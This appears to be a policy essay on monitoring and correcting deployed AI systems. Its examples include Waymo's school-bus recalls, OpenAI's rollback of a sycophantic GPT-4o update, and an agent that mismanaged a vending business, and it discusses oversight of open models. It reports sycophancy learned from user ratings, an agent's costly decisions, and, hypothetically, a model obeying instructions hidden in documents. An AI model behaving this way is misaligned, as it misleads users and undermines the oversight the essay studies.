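NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident with a different cause, which happened in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a collision.

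The November repair stopped the software from giving priority to clearing the way for a bus, so it could not correct a remote worker's wrong answer. A possible remedy would be to keep the car stationary whenever its cameras show a stop arm, whatever the remote worker replies. The case also shows that a vehicle's incident record has to include the software version and what remote staff saw and answered. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers also did badly, but the law requires every vehicle to stop.

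Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. Waymo's explanation does not cover any that happened before the August release.

### Whether the repair worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair on 17 November 2025, but NHTSA did not publish the total. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

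According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Police do not cite every violation, and the first case that Waymo itself found led to no citation. Few school buses also ran in several of those months, because schools close for the summer.

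The repair could still have helped substantially without solving the problem, despite NHTSA's finding. Suppose the agency counted 50 incidents, 20 in the eight weeks before the repair was complete and 30 in the year after. If that year contained about 35 school weeks, the rate fell from 2.5 a week to less than one. If Waymo's cars also drove more miles per week after the repair, the rate per mile fell even further.

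To settle the matter, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. The school districts cannot supply that number. Waymo's records are the obvious source, but if a car does not recognise a school bus, its log may not show that it met one. The cameras on the buses provide a check that does not depend on Waymo's software. A regulator could match the camera footage to Waymo's logs by time and place, and use the mismatches to estimate how many violations the company's monitoring misses.

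Waymo's overall safety record could not have revealed this fault, because a fleet can be very safe on average and still behave dangerously in one uncommon situation. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the company's figure that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

### Restricting a fleet before a repair is ready

A fleet owner can also limit where its cars go while it works on a repair. Waymo issued one recall in 2026 because its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA, Waymo had not finished a repair, so the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, and all affected cars had this interim update by 20 April. Waymo issued another recall because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving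 at speed. NHTSA says the company restricted freeway driving in response.

The freeway problem returned, and Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed-lane incidents, and again over a separate failure to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

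Restricting the fleet was quick each time. Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder, because a car that stays off freeways produces no evidence about how it would behave on them. Waymo could test the repair in simulation, on closed tracks and with a safety driver, and then return a few cars at a time to freeways.

The two cases also show how much a local body's legal power matters. California could revoke Waymo's permission to use a type of road. The Austin district had better evidence about school buses than anyone else outside the company, but it could only ask Waymo to stop and was still asking in January.

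### Updates to hosted models

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained publicly within days. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

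OpenAI's account of the episode, published in May 2025, explains why its checks had failed. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it used to measure quality. These ratings contributed to the problem because people tend to reward agreement.

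This fault was corrected far faster than the one in the school bus case, because OpenAI only had to change software on its own servers. But it had also reached every ChatGPT user within about a day. Sycophancy was easy to notice in conversation, but a slight rise in wrong answers about tax rules would probably have gone unnoticed for much longer.

A deployer that stays on a fixed version of a hosted model only delays the next change, and the host may still alter the filters or tools around the model.

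A fixed set of questions, like the nightly test suggested for medical devices, can reveal that a model has changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was worse at following an instruction to reason step by step. A product that relied on that instruction would have started to fail, even though the model had not necessarily become less capable.

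Suppose a city uses a hosted model to answer questions about parking rules, and an update raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 10%. The city asks 330 test questions every night and raises an alarm if at least 29 answers are wrong. If errors occur independently, the city has about an 80% chance of detecting the change on the first night and would get roughly one false alarm a year. Unlike a hospital, the city can write down the right answers in advance and test whenever it likes.

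But if the city tests only facts about parking, it might never notice that the chatbot has begun to agree with residents who wrongly insist their fines are illegal. So it should also review a sample of real conversations.

Drift itself is hard to define for a general-purpose model, because validated behaviour depends on a stated purpose and such a model has no short list of purposes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these models' capabilities depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the surrounding software, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse them. The city can define validated behaviour for its parking service, but the host cannot define it for every customer.

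The EU's AI Act places some duties on the host. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep its technical documentation up to date and to give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

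Neither article sets a notice period for changes in behaviour. The documentation goes to companies that build systems, so a city that buys a finished chatbot may never see it. An update like the one to GPT-4o would probably not be reportable unless it led to, for example, serious harm to a person's health. The FDA hopes foundation-model developers will promise to announce updates. The EU could require hosts to do so, and to keep the old version available long enough for deployers to compare the two.

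### Monitoring agents

An AI agent takes actions over time, such as ordering goods or changing files, with little human supervision. Its performance can vary between sites as much as a medical tool's. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. At Anthropic's offices, an improved version with a second agent acting as chief executive did much better than the first version. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same improved system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

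The example is small, and the two groups of customers may have treated the agent very differently. That possible difference also makes the example relevant, because a successful trial at one office was a poor guide to how the agent would perform at the next. Counting wrong answers would have missed much of the problem, since the losses built up over many separate decisions. The owner of such an agent needs a log of its actions and limits on what it may do, such as a cap on spending without approval.

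Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to agents because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks, and a distinct role for each company involved. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's payment service, and each company may know little about the others' parts. They also conclude that regulators who check only periodically lack the means to supervise agents effectively or intervene when necessary. Many agents fall outside the Act's high-risk category, so the duties that apply to a medical tool would not apply to them.

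Some of the technology for closer monitoring already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while people are using it, and found commercial technology in production for 15. But this technology may fall well short of what a regulator needs, and Ansari considers it ready only where the deployer cooperates. Monitoring every request also exposes more about users than monitoring a company's training runs does. A regulator could intrude less by asking hosts for counts of blocked or reversed actions and examining full logs only after a serious incident.

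### Openly released models

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot switch off or update their copies. Download counts do not show how many copies are in use. A hospital might download a model once and install it on 20 computers, while an automated test might download it 500 times and delete it each time.

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program that runs on devices sold by the American company comma.ai. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The agency learned of the crashes from company reports, a consumer complaint and contacts with the police.

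Comma.ai reported that the device in one of the fatal crashes seemed to have been running third-party software. If so, investigators have to find out which version was installed, who wrote it, and whether it has the same fault as comma.ai's own software. An official update might never reach that device. NHTSA still has a company to investigate, because comma.ai sells the hardware. When people run a model on ordinary computers, a regulator may have no such company to investigate.

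Websites that host downloads can remove a faulty model or add a warning, which limits new copies but does not affect existing ones. Cloud companies can do more when customers run a model on rented computers. Ansari cites proposals that these companies keep records and enforce rules, but notes that such controls do not cover copies on people's own machines. Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards by retraining it, though controls that a platform applies from outside may remain in place.

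Sector rules are probably the most useful remaining tool, because they apply to how a model is used, not to its download. A company that builds an openly released model into a medical device is the device's maker and has all of a maker's duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the maker's duties for it. These duties matter because Article 53 exempts many open models from its documentation rules, though not models with systemic risk.

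Suppose researchers find that a popular open model follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A banking regulator could ask all 200 banks it supervises whether they use the model, learn that 30 do, and give those 30 a month to replace or protect it. That would cover the places in banking where a failure could harm the most customers, though it would not reach hobbyists or criminals.

Open release also helps with control because a downloaded copy does not change until its user changes it. A deployer can validate one version and keep it for years, and outside researchers can test that exact version without the developer's permission. The danger is that the copy also keeps its faults, including those the developer has since repaired.

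### The arrangements compared

| | Who can see how the copies behave | How quickly a correction reaches them | Risk of simultaneous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital AI | The maker sees the software, and each hospital sees its own patients | A hospital can suspend its tool the same day; undoing an update everywhere takes hours to days | High after a shared update, low for a scanner fault |
| Robotaxi fleet | The company sees most events, but not those its cars fail to recognise | Waymo installed the school bus repair in 12 days, though violations continued | High, because cars share software, but some faults appear only on certain roads |
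| Hosted model | The host sees requests and answers, but seldom their consequences | OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day | Very high, except for customers who keep a fixed version |
| Openly released model | Nobody sees all of the copies | Each user decides, and some never install a correction | Low for a faulty update, high for a fault in the original weights |
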